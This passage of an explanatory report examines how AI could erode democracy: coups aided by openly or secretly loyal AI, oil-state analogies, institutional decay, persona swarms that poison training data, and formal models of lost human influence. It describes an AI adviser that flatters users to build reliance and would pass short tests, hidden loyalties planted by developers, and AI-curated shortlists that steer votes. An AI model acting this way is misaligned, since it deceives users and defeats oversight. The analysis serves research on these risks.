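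Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup easier. The first is AI openly loyal to one leader. A head of government could replace officials sworn to uphold the constitution with systems that follow any instruction the leader gives. The second is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve a government or the public but secretly serves whoever built or altered it. The third is exclusive access. If a few people at one company or in one government had far better AI than anyone else, nobody else could match their planning or see what they were doing.

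Their proposed safeguards mostly try to recreate the obstacles that human accomplices used to supply:

- Developers would write rules requiring their systems to refuse to help with a coup, and would put the same rules in government contracts.
- Independent teams would audit systems for hidden loyalties, and strong security would make it harder for anyone to insert one.
- Developers would share information about what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and would give several independent bodies access to the most capable systems.
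- Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would direct enough of it to take over.
- Legislatures would hire enough technical staff to oversee both the companies and the executive.

An AI that refuses unlawful orders could be a more reliable check on power than an official, who might be frightened or bribed. But the people best placed to stage a coup are often the people who would write and enforce the rules about which orders an AI refuses. A president who wants obedient military systems can ask for them, and the head of a company can order staff to remove a restriction. Somebody also has to decide what counts as unlawful during a constitutional crisis, when both sides usually claim that the law supports them. Letting AI systems decide gives them a political role that few people would want them to have.

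Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning and on the long record of ordinary coups. But this argument needs fewer steps than the drift argument. It requires only that AI can replace the particular people whose refusal would otherwise stop the coup, even if human labour keeps its value in the wider economy.

### What happened in countries that live on oil

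Researchers can test the drift argument against a historical precedent. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that gets much of its income from rents, such as oil revenue from foreign buyers, rather than from taxing its own people. Drago and Laine took their title from the "resource curse", the idea that such income harms a country. If governments that do not need their citizens' money become less answerable to them, oil states should be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

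*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The study scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and tested whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted the score five years later. The model controlled for income per head, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the country's earlier score and the calendar year. Each additional percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. For a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, the difference was about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm goods did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to private sellers.

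The effect was much smaller in richer countries. In the model, an oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head was $800 before the discovery, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Norway, Britain and the United States showed no discernible harm.

Ross also tested how oil might make governments less democratic. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic, and adding taxes to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. In a separate test, military spending accounted for another 6%. These results support the idea that rulers with oil money can avoid taxing people and pay for repression. However, the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years, which weakens the case that taxation creates a lasting bargain between citizens and the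 state.

A more serious weakness is that the oil effect lost statistical significance in a model with fixed effects, as Ross reported in a footnote. Such a model in essence compares each country with itself at other times. This removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as culture or colonial history, that might explain both why Kuwait has oil money and why it is not a democracy.

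Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this sort of comparison for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, using data going back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. Eight did, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no evidence of a resource curse in statistical models covering up to 163 countries.

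Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and models and found that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. For most of the two centuries Haber and Menaldo studied, therefore, rulers did not have the money that was supposed to free them from depending on their citizens.

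Andersen and Ross also objected to studying oil states without comparing them with other countries. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratised much faster. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate, 1.74% and 1.67% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 1.56% for oil producers and 3.70% for the rest.

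The gap is large, but its exact size depends on when the change began. In one of Andersen and Ross's fixed-effects models, a rise of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. They acknowledge that they could not prove nationalisation was the cause, because the records of it are poor. They also estimate that oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers after 1984, so other influences evidently mattered far more.

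Researchers still disagree about oil's political effects. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, judged the evidence robust that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of political freedom. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any political curse falls overwhelmingly on the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers, became democracies at the end of the last century. Smith and Waldner think oil may have helped some new democracies last.

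The best-supported claim is that, since about 1980, oil money has probably helped some authoritarian governments survive. There is much less reason to think it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Andersen and Ross mention other studies that found no average effect on democracies.

### How far AI income resembles oil income

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. AI would not run out, and it could replace the soldiers and officials as well as the taxpayers. It could also make other workers' skills worthless, which oil revenue does not do. In these respects, evidence from oil states may understate the danger.

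The comparison with oil is weaker on ownership. Andersen and Ross found an effect only in the period after governments had captured the oil money, whereas the leading American AI companies are privately owned and collect their own income. A government that taxes them faces owners who can lobby, sue or fund its opponents. Those owners might restrain the government or come to control it, and statistics about state-owned oil provide little evidence about which is more likely. The analogy fits best where an authoritarian state already tightly controls its companies.

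Oil states also show that people can lose political influence without becoming poor. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty.

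Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what each ruling elite needed to do to stay in power, and argue that rulers share more when they see a threat to their survival. If they are right, AI could remove the incentive that made Oman's government generous, because a ruler with automated security forces would have less to fear from an unhappy population. People would then depend on the ruler's goodwill.

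### Competition, constitutions and wide access

Competition is the most obvious obstacle to a takeover by one group. If several companies have systems of similar ability, none has exclusive access, and a rival or a legislature can use its own AI to see what the others are doing. This protection could fail if automated research let one developer pull far ahead, which the 80,000 Hours profile treats as a serious possibility. Competition does little to stop the drift towards replacing people, though, because it is one of the causes. Rivalry between countries may even leave citizens worse off at home, since two governments can keep each other in check abroad while neither has much need of its own population.

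Constitutions have protected democracy better than the comparison with oil might suggest. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has put the revenue into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. This is good evidence that a strong democracy can survive when its government no longer depends on taxing its people's work, but it is weaker evidence about AI because Norway's government still depends on human officials, judges and soldiers.

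Kulveit and colleagues add that using one institution to compensate for another can shift the problem instead of solving it, since people who live on state support depend on the state more than taxpayers do. Davidson's proposal to give everyone money to invest would reduce that dependence, but people's right to the returns would still depend on courts and officials enforcing it.

Drago and Laine propose spreading AI widely. They want developers to build tools that make people more productive rather than replace them, and eventually to give everyone AI that they control. They would pair this with better defences against disasters such as engineered pandemics, because fear of catastrophe is a strong argument for putting AI under central control. They also want more democratic institutions.

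People can have access to AI without owning the land, energy and computing power it runs on, which Drago and Laine themselves expect to keep their value when labour does not. Someone with an excellent AI assistant but no property would still have to rent computing power from a company that could raise the price or cut them off. The assistant might help them organise, spot corruption or find a lawyer, which would make a secret seizure of power harder, but it would not give the owners of data centres a reason to need them.

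## The argument that AI weakens courts, universities, the press and public debate

Institutions could also weaken without anyone seizing power. Hartzog and Silbey argue that everyday use of AI damages courts, universities and the press, even when the software works as its makers intended. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their definition of AI includes chatbots, facial recognition and content-moderation software. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praised the article but thought its criticisms applied to current generative AI, not to every kind of AI that people might build.

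Hartzog and Silbey start from what scholars of technology call affordances, the uses that an object's design encourages. A mug's design, for example, encourages people to lift it to their mouths. AI encourages people to hand over work, and Hartzog and Silbey expect organisations short of time and money to do so. They describe three results: people lose expertise, decisions skip the stage at which somebody would have objected, and colleagues deal with one another less.

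### A student learning a discipline

A history student who writes an essay on the causes of a war has to read conflicting accounts, choose between them and defend the choice to a teacher who may disagree. If a chatbot writes the essay, the student can get the grade without practising these skills. Hartzog and Silbey think this harms the university as well as the student. Universities decide what counts as knowledge through peer review, in which specialists judge one another's work, and today's students will be the specialists of the 2040s. Workplaces face a similar problem, because new employees learn much of their job from the people who did it before them.

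Hartzog and Silbey expect this harm whether AI is right or wrong. When it is right, people stop practising, so fewer of them know how to find and repair its mistakes when it is wrong. No level of AI performance would therefore count against the argument, but evidence that regular users keep their skills would. So far there is little evidence either way. They cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. This is a reason for concern, but people's impressions of their own effort don't show that a profession has lost its expertise.

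They also claim that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces original ideas. That claim now looks weak, since AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But the argument about students doesn't depend on it, because better AI gives students even less reason to practise.

### A judge giving reasons

Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who sentences someone for fraud to far more prison time than the prosecutor recommended or than similar defendants recently received. The explanation is that an AI system has calculated the best balance between deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping the offender off the streets, but nobody can say how.

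The defendant now has little to dispute, because an appeal usually challenges a judge's reasons. Other people can't tell what sentence they would get for the same conduct. The judge has also avoided questions that call for judgement, such as whether this defendant has really taken responsibility for the crime. When officials explain a rule, people can argue with it and sometimes get it changed, but if the rule is hidden in software, nobody in the courtroom can examine the moral choice its developers made.

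Hartzog and Silbey add that software has no reason to defy its superiors. They contrast it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm.

The sentencing example fits older risk-scoring software better than a modern chatbot, which can write pages of reasons on request. Those reasons may not be the real basis for the sentence imposed, but judges can rationalise their decisions too. Accountability is the more lasting problem, because a judge could sign whatever the software recommends. But a judge who used AI to find relevant cases, then reasoned through them alone, would avoid most of this problem.

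### A newsroom checking a story

A reporter with a damaging story about a mayor normally has to get it past an editor, who asks who else has confirmed it, and the conversation may be slow and unpleasant. A chatbot can review the draft in seconds, but chatbots tend to agree with their users. Hartzog and Silbey think people learn to handle disagreement, pick up their organisation's standards and develop a shared purpose by arguing with colleagues. Journalists also have to tell the public things it would rather not hear, and Hartzog and Silbey worry that this may become harder if people get used to chatbots that agree with them.

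Their evidence on relations between colleagues comes from a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the recipients, 54% saw the sender as less creative, 49% as less reliable and 42% as less trustworthy. People probably also think less of colleagues who send them bad work made without AI, so the survey doesn't show how much of the damage comes from AI.

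The press also has to compete with large amounts of AI-generated material. Even before AI, refuting a false story took much more effort than producing one. This difference matters more as false stories become easier to produce.

### What Hartzog and Silbey document

The sentencing judge is imaginary, as is the taxpayer in another of their examples, who receives a $100,000 bill from an AI system that the government cannot explain. Most of the real cases they cite are failures at particular organisations. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration said that its AI system, Elsa, made up studies. A school phone policy in Alaska cited research that AI had invented. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart.

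In the first two cases, people noticed the false studies, so error correction had not failed completely. DOGE is a better example of a government removing people who might have objected to its decisions. But its leaders wanted to cut agencies anyway, and it's hard to know how much less damage they would have done without AI.

These cases also don't show that the harm is inevitable, which the phrase "death sentence" implies. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson propose using AI in government offices only if people remain clearly accountable, staff can verify that it works, and it does not undermine the office's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that organisations often weaken such rules when people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly. This claim is as much about human behaviour as about AI, and one of their footnotes contains a counterexample. Commercial legal databases, including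 Lexis, once offered universities discounts if law schools trained students on their products. Universities responded by building free public databases of legal information.

Hartzog and Silbey want lawmakers to ban some uses of AI, but their examples are facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. Banning these would do little for students, judges or reporters.

### Perlman's question: compared to what?

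Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote a response to the article. In its abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind institutions as they ought to work, with accountable courts and universities devoted to free inquiry, but real courts are often slow and expensive. Perlman asks when AI would make these problems worse and when it might reduce them.

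Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both pieces for the online journal Jotwell, quotes Perlman's most useful example, a tenant who is facing eviction and cannot afford a lawyer. For that tenant, the alternative to imperfect AI help is no help at all rather than a competent lawyer, so a chatbot that gets some things wrong may still be an improvement. The point is still reasonable even though, as Horwitz notes, Perlman's law school has embraced AI enthusiastically and Perlman used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help draft the response.

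Perlman's example mainly concerns the person who needs help, while Hartzog and Silbey focus on the court. Both could be right, because each tenant might be better off with a chatbot even if the court became slower for everyone as many more people filed documents. A fair comparison would therefore have to measure the effects on both tenants and the court.

### Decline before AI

Horwitz considers Perlman's question somewhat beside the point, because he values the article for its attention to the roles, rules and commitments that hold an institution together. The difficulty he sees is that these had already been weakening for years, and he compares AI to an "accelerant" poured over a burning house. In 2020, for example, reporters at the *New York Times* publicly criticised James Bennet, who ran the opinion pages, and Bennet lost the job after the publisher gave in to them. Horwitz thinks a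 healthy newspaper would have told the reporters that another department's decisions were none of their business.

Hartzog and Silbey partly agree. They acknowledge that institutions were already fragile and draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam's book *Bowling Alone*, which traces a decline in American community life to the 1960s. But people may disagree about what decline looks like. Horwitz treats a staff revolt as a symptom of it, whereas Hartzog and Silbey praise employees who challenge their superiors.

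Public trust in institutions was falling before chatbots existed, so a further fall after 2022 would prove little about AI's effect. Researchers would need to show that trust fell faster where people used AI more, and that nothing else explained the difference.

### A comparison that could settle the dispute

The best test would introduce AI into similar courts at different times, in an order drawn by lot. Researchers would record how each court worked beforehand, flaws included, and compare courts that had AI with those still waiting for it. Speed would be one measure, but Hartzog and Silbey could accept that AI makes courts faster and still be right. Researchers would also need to know:

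- how often appeal courts overturned decisions, and whether they caught mistakes that researchers had found independently
- whether people who lost could say why, and whether they accepted the result as fair
- whether staff could still do the work without AI after several years

If courts with AI did as well as courts without it on all of these measures, the claim that AI damages institutions by design would be hard to defend. If they worked faster but their staff could no longer spot errors, the result would support Hartzog and Silbey's argument.

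A separate trial could test Perlman's example by randomly assigning people to a lawyer, a chatbot or no help. Without random assignment, the effect of AI is hard to isolate. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts in 2025, up from a long-run average of about 11%. Shah and Levy could only compare 2025 with earlier years, because everyone with an internet connection gained access to chatbots at the same time. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement could also have brought more people to court.

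Even a good trial would miss some effects. Trust in the courts is partly national, so a scandal in one court could affect trust in all of them, including those that don't use AI. Skills may also take longer to disappear than any trial would last. Horwitz suggests that the two sides disagree about what to do in the meantime. Perlman wants to weigh costs against benefits for each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as applying a precautionary principle, under which a catastrophic and irreversible threat justifies acting before the evidence is complete. It therefore matters whether a court could recover by withdrawing the software. It probably could while experienced staff remained, but recovery would be much harder once they had retired with no trained replacements.

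### Coordinated AI personas

Hartzog and Silbey mostly discuss AI that institutions adopt themselves. Outsiders could also use AI to interfere with public debate, which elections and the press depend on. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that one operator could run thousands of AI personas posing as ordinary people.

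They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages, which made them easier to detect. Each member of a swarm could have its own slang, interests and posting habits.

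This is a forecast by experts rather than a measurement of what swarms have done. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments behave. They support parts of the argument with evidence that AI has changed people's beliefs in laboratory experiments and that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

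Schroeder and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large influence campaign on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human staff are expensive and slow to adjust their messages, and that AI could remove these limits. But the campaign may also have failed because posts from strangers rarely change how people vote, and making posts cheaper would not change that.

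### Synthetic consensus and independent judgement

Synthetic consensus is a false appearance of wide agreement produced by many coordinated AI personas. Suppose an operator wants the public to accept a postponed election. The personas might first spend months chatting about ordinary things in groups for parents, veterans and football fans. Some would then post doubts about the electoral commission, each in the style of its group, while others liked their posts. Someone who belonged to two of these groups would think that people with little in common had reached the same conclusion. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people rely more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, so some would change their minds and repeat the doubts.

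The danger is greater because groups often judge well only when their members judge independently. If many people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel out. They cancel much less if everyone has heard the same rumour. In statistics, if n people's errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average guess is only as reliable as that of

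n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. When ρ is zero, a thousand people count as a thousand. When ρ is 0.1, they count as about ten. A swarm could do more harm than a chance rumour because its operator would choose the direction of the error. The personas also make the evidence look stronger than it is, since readers may count a thousand opinions where there is only one.

People were never fully independent, because they read the same newspapers and listen to the same politicians. Schroeder and colleagues accept that social media had already weakened independence further. But readers usually know that a newspaper is one source, whereas a swarm would hide that its opinions come from a single operator.

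Exposing a swarm might not restore trust. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may want people to find out, because the discovery makes people suspicious. People could then dismiss real critics as bots, or retreat to private groups, which can be safer and better moderated but may expose their members to fewer opposing views.

### Contaminating training data

A swarm could also influence people through the AI models they consult. Developers train these models on text from the web, so an operator could publish large amounts of fabricated discussion in the hope that models trained on it will repeat the claims. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. Someone who doubted a swarm's claim might then ask a chatbot and get what looks like independent confirmation.

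Their main example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and get few visitors. This suggests that its operators are aiming at the programs that collect training data. The network's design is reasonable evidence of their intent, but it doesn't show how much the articles have changed any model. Developers can remove duplicate pages fairly easily, but varied text from a swarm would be harder to filter out.

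### Proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect to stop every swarm, so they propose making swarms more expensive and easier to detect. Platforms would search continuously for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain, and would submit to public audits. Nobody would have to rule on which posts are true. However, real protest movements also coordinate in sudden bursts, so a detector could flag genuine citizens, and operators could train swarms to imitate those citizens. Researchers would test the detectors against simulated swarms. Users could also turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides suspicious posts.

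Requiring proof that a person controls each account would make mass manipulation more expensive, but millions of people online have no identification, and hackers can take over verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may also need anonymity to speak safely. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour systems that verify users while letting them post anonymously.

They also suggest using AI to send clearly labelled replies to manipulation, but warn that a government could use the same tool to suppress dissent. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies, would publish verified reports of incidents.

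Platforms have little financial reason to cooperate, because fake accounts increase the activity that brings in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues propose stopping content spread by swarms from earning revenue, publishing audited figures on bot traffic, and excluding rule-breaking platforms from app stores or advertising markets. Most of these measures would need political support, but the researchers acknowledge that politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information.

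## Formal models of lost human influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence gradually, but they offer no way to measure the loss. Two formal models published in 2026 are attempts at such a measure. The first counts the groups that can settle a collective decision, and the second follows a single person who takes advice from an AI system.

### Decisive coalitions

The coalition model comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) present it in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. It is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* explains the idea it relies on, the decisive coalition, which the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision whenever they all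 agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three or more members are decisive, but only groups of exactly three are minimal.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning how widely a body shares the power to settle decisions
- the size of its minimal coalitions
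- the composition of its minimal coalitions, meaning how many members are human and how many are AI

They also describe three ways people could lose influence. Fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may join the groups that decide, or AI systems may control which options reach the people deciding.

The process ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Its members could together settle everything without anyone else, and no group could settle anything without all of them. This state need not involve AI. A human dictator is a decisive coalition of one, and a committee that requires unanimity has only one minimal coalition, the whole committee. The number of coalitions is therefore alarming only in combination with who belongs to them.

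The mathematics also does not make the end state permanent, since a committee that decides by unanimity could agree at any time to adopt majority rule. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux gives three practical reasons why people might not regain control. The AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive and complicated. These are plausible empirical claims that need their own evidence.

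### A board of five

Suppose five people sit on a board that decides by majority. Any three of them are just enough to win a vote, so the board has ten minimal winning coalitions. The table compares this board with three others.

| Board | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All-human minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Two humans replaced: three humans, two AI | 3 | 10 | 1 |
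| Two AI seats added: five humans, two AI | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Two humans removed: three humans | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Replacing two people with AI systems leaves humans with 60% of the votes but only one all-human minimal coalition. The three remaining people can outvote the AI systems only if they all agree. With two extra AI seats, humans hold 71% of the votes, and five of the 35 minimal coalitions are all-human. On the smaller human board, composition does not change, because every coalition is still entirely human. The other two metrics do change, with the number of minimal coalitions falling from ten to three and their size from three to two.

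These counts could be misleading because they treat each AI seat as a separate member. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. If both AI seats on the five-member board run the same model and always vote together, they amount to one member with two votes. The board then has four minimal coalitions, three that pair the AI with one person and one made up of all three people. The people can therefore overrule the AI only if all three agree. If each person voted by tossing a coin, the AI would be on the winning side seven times in eight, and each person five times in eight.

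Giving a seat to an AI could also increase human influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats deployed AI systems as procedures for combining people's preferences, which the public could control collectively. A system that voted as 10,000 residents had instructed might represent the public better than one appointed board member. The composition metric would still count the change as a loss of human seats.

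### Choosing the shortlist

An AI system can determine a result without having a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example in which three people rank options A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Now suppose an AI system shortlists two of the three options and the people vote between them. If it leaves out C, A wins. If it leaves out A, B wins, and if it leaves out B, C wins. The system can therefore determine the winner, even though only humans vote and they all vote for the option they prefer. All three minimal coalitions still contain only humans, so counting them would not reveal the AI's influence.

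The system has less control over the outcome when one option would beat each of the others, because it can stop that option winning only by leaving it off the list. Somebody may then ask why it is missing. Boudreaux regards control of the agenda as the subtlest of the three pathways because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw. Ministers already depend on officials to choose which proposals reach them, but a widely used AI model could leave the same kinds of option off thousands of shortlists.

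### A person who relies on an AI adviser

Advice can also change a decision without removing any options. Some AI safety researchers have proposed "boxing" a powerful system by restricting it to answering questions, since people could then ignore its answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks whether this would protect someone who consulted the system repeatedly.

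In each round of the model, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes according to

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the adviser's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and no fading, someone who starts by ignoring the adviser follows it 10% of the time after one such message and 19% after two. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later the driver can't reconstruct the route alone.

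The main assumption is that the adviser's own messages change how much the person relies on it. If something outside the relationship fixed ε, one check at the start would be enough. Oberman also assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done, which is realistic for a chatbot. Under that assumption, more reliance never increases what the person can be sure of achieving.

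Oberman's index of lost control compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can expect now, judged by their original goals. It has three parts:

lost control = harm already done + lost guarantee − credit for good advice

The harm already done is the loss from being steered into a worse situation. The lost guarantee is the gap between what the person could achieve alone from their current situation and what they could still secure if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. The credit is for advice better than the worst case.

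### When building reliance pays

Suppose that the adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a more flattering and slightly less useful one that builds reliance. The flattering answer costs it an amount c of approval now. But people who rely on the adviser second-guess it less and rate it more highly, which adds α to its approval in every later round for each unit of reliance. The adviser discounts future approval by a factor γ per round. If the person starts with no reliance and none fades, a flattering answer in the first of τ rounds earns the adviser

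αη(γ + γ² + … + γ^(τ−1))

Oberman gives an example with α = 1, η = 0.01, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. The flattering answer gains the adviser about 0.097 over fifteen rounds, which is less than the loss c, and about 0.102 over sixteen, which is more. An adviser that maximises approval therefore never builds reliance if its memory of the user is wiped every fifteen rounds, but does if it is wiped every sixteen. Without wipes, it builds reliance until the user follows it about 47% of the time, or about 90% if γ is 0.99.

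The reward is the same in each case, so a system that would build reliance over months could pass a test that used only short conversations. Oberman proves more generally that no check of the person's initial reliance can limit the eventual loss unless it also accounts for how far ahead the adviser plans. An external cap on ε would limit the lost guarantee, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its reason to build reliance, but neither measure would undo harm already done. Oberman adds that the people enforcing a cap would probably be AI users themselves.

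An earlier paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), simulated an AI whose suggestions nudged a person's choices, and the person lost agency as a result. Oberman's model adds an adviser that gains from increasing its influence.

The two 2026 models can be combined. If each member of the five-person board independently followed the same AI adviser 70% of the time, a majority would follow it in about 84% of decisions, even though all ten minimal coalitions would still consist entirely of humans.

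### Inputs that nobody has measured

Oberman's theorem rules out a class of safety checks if its assumptions hold, and the coalition model shows exactly how a change in membership alters who can settle a decision. Neither shows that humans are losing influence in any real institution. Nobody has measured how much a typical chatbot message builds reliance, how fast reliance fades, how much extra approval it brings, or how far ahead deployed systems effectively plan. The threshold between fifteen and sixteen rounds comes from numbers chosen for illustration.

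The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent. Unknown to the specialists, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of several analytical choices. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. In Oberman's terms, ε would be about 0.72, because someone who followed the agent 72% of the time and otherwise chose at random would agree with it 86% of the time.

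This was a single task, so it can't show whether reliance grows with use. The agent also argued honestly for its option, and some specialists may have found the argument convincing. Oberman's model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Asking people how much they rely on AI would not settle these questions, because more than half of the specialists considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

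The coalition model needs different data, because a body's written rules show who has a vote but not who has influence. Boudreaux wants to track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose. Nobody yet knows how far these trends could go before people could no longer reverse them.

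In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define risk partly by the difference between what AI can do and what people can control, but they concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Christiano worries that measurement may also get harder as AI systems grow more complex, and EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* includes this concern.

### Why a lower human share can still produce better decisions

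Suppose that the board's decisions have right answers and that each of its five human members is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right about 68% of the time. If two AI systems that are each right 90% of the time replace two of the people, the majority is right about 88% of the time, or about 86% if the two systems always make the same mistakes. The replacement reduces the number of all-human minimal coalitions from ten to one, but it also reduces the board's mistakes by more than half.

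This reasoning works for questions such as whether a bridge is safe. It works less well for deciding whether the town should spend its money on the bridge or a school, because the answer depends partly on whose interests should count for more. Having people decide that second kind of question may matter in itself.

Oberman's model also separates control from results. An adviser that always recommended what the person would have done anyway would leave their life unchanged, and the index of lost control would be zero. But the more the person relied on it, the less they could secure if the advice turned bad. How much this matters depends on whether they could stop relying on it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a society that hands decisions to AI is not permanently disempowered if its people keep the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

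Those safeguards depend on people who still know enough to use them. MIT describes a model in which moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI does more harm than good because people stop making the effort to learn that sustains their shared knowledge. The AI members that raised the board's accuracy to 88% could leave the other three members with less reason to study the questions, and only those three could outvote the AI if it started to go wrong.

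## Experiments on political persuasion by AI

Researchers have measured how much a conversation with AI changes people's political opinions, but nobody has measured how quickly people come to rely on an AI adviser. Most of the persuasion experiments test overt persuasion, in which the AI openly argues for a position, and they find large effects. A field experiment from November 2026 tested stealth persuasion, in which an AI assistant inserts arguments during ordinary use without telling the user. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion changed opinions about a tenth as much as a single overt conversation.

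### How researchers measure persuasion

Each experiment randomly assigns people to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The control group often chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the persuasion caused the difference.

Researchers report the difference in percentage points or in standard deviations. In the British experiments on opinion, participants rate their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, from 0 to 100. A ten-point effect is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved ten points or that one person in five moved fifty. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. On a yes-or-no question, a one-point effect means that one more person in every hundred said yes.

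A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so researchers can use it to compare results from different scales. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 64% of it, and a shift of 0.034 moves them above about 51%.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

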